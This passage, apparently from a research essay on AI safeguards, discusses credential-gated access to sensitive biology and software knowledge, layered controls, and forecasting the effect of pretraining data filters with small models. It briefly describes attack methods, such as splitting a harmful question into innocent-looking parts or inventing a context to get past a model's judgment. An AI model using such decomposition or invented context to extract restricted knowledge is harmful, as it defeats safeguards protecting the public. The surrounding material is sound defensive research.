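Wybitul's May 2025 proposal divides sensitive knowledge into categories and sets a check for each. In its biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for editing genes require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system checks each answer as the model produces it, and can refuse, or allow a doubtful answer and log it for review. This would make it harder for an attacker to get a harmful answer by splitting the question into innocent-looking ones, because those would require credentials too.

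Wybitul argues that a provider can avoid inconveniencing honest users by first applying checks only to requests it would otherwise refuse, so that verified users gain access and nobody loses any. Extending the checks to questions that models now answer would inconvenience some honest users, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering everything about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That estimate doesn't carry over to software, where a rule covering everything about bugs would affect far more queries because people use models so much for programming.

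Wybitul also acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. A certificate shows a person's identity and training but not their intentions, and thieves can steal credentials.

In a February 2026 paper, Siddiqui and colleagues argue for controls at three levels: the training data, the model's weights and the system around the model. They recommend system controls for cases in which a model combines harmless knowledge into something harmful. High transfer suggests that a model might do this. They argue that even a model that reliably follows good values needs separate controls, because it judges requests by their context and attackers can invent a context.

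Their definition of control is stricter than Wybitul's. They want hard limits that apply to everyone, including verified laboratories, though they admit that dual-use knowledge makes absolute limits difficult to define. Such limits may be right for their own example, instructions on making a pathogen deadlier, but work badly for a skill that defenders use every day, such as finding software flaws. Wybitul's approach seems a better fit for that skill.

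A developer can combine these options, for example by filtering out exploit guides and restricting access to what remains. Siddiqui and colleagues mention research suggesting that removing all undesirable text can make a model harder to control later, because it never learns to represent what it should avoid. But Rathi and Radford found that they could still align their token-filtered models on the removed domain, so this isn't always a problem.

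### What can break the forecast

Small models can't write browser exploits with or without a filter, so a test that counts successful exploits would show no effect. A better measure is the probability the model gives to a correct solution, which can change long before the model solves anything. *DataDecide* found that such measures made several benchmarks, including two for coding, more than 80% predictable at a billion parameters using 0.01% of the compute. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models whose answers were no better than guesses could still be informative about larger ones. Neither study tested models as large as the leading commercial ones, and success at a long task can rise quickly once each step becomes reliable.

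Trends can also change for technical reasons. In Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter GRAM model, performance on virology, the domain the model was meant to keep, rose unexpectedly. They attribute this to an interaction between model size and training settings. For elicitation, they fine-tuned models of every size on the same amount of restricted text, which was a smaller share of the larger models' training data. This may explain part of the larger models' apparent resistance.

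A filtering forecast usually stops before reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes existing behaviours more likely from training that extends what a model can do. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviours more likely, in which case the filter's effect should mostly last. But a model that spends months practising on code and seeing the results could learn some exploitation for itself. Moonshot's filtered model still gained most of the exploit skill that the unfiltered version did, although it may have learned the basics earlier. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would preserve the separation between their modules. The developer can give the filtered and unfiltered small models the same coding practice and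 test them again, provided the models are good enough to learn from it.

Labeling errors can make the prediction wrong if experts label the data for the small runs but a classifier labels it for the full run. The small runs then test a different filter from the one the full run will use. The developer should use the same classifier for both, and deliberately add labeling errors to some of the small runs to see how quickly the results get worse.

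Loss can rise without the model becoming worse at the task. When Shilov and colleagues switched off parameters, the model could give relevant words such low probabilities that the loss overstated how much it had forgotten. They corrected for this by training a small adjustment to each word's probability before measuring the loss. They also checked the loss token by token, because a few extreme values can raise the average while the model still predicts most of the subject well. In their biology test, the rise was spread broadly across tokens. Loss also can't measure what a model can do by trial and error, so the largest of the small models should attempt simple versions of the real tasks, such as crashing a short program and then repairing it.
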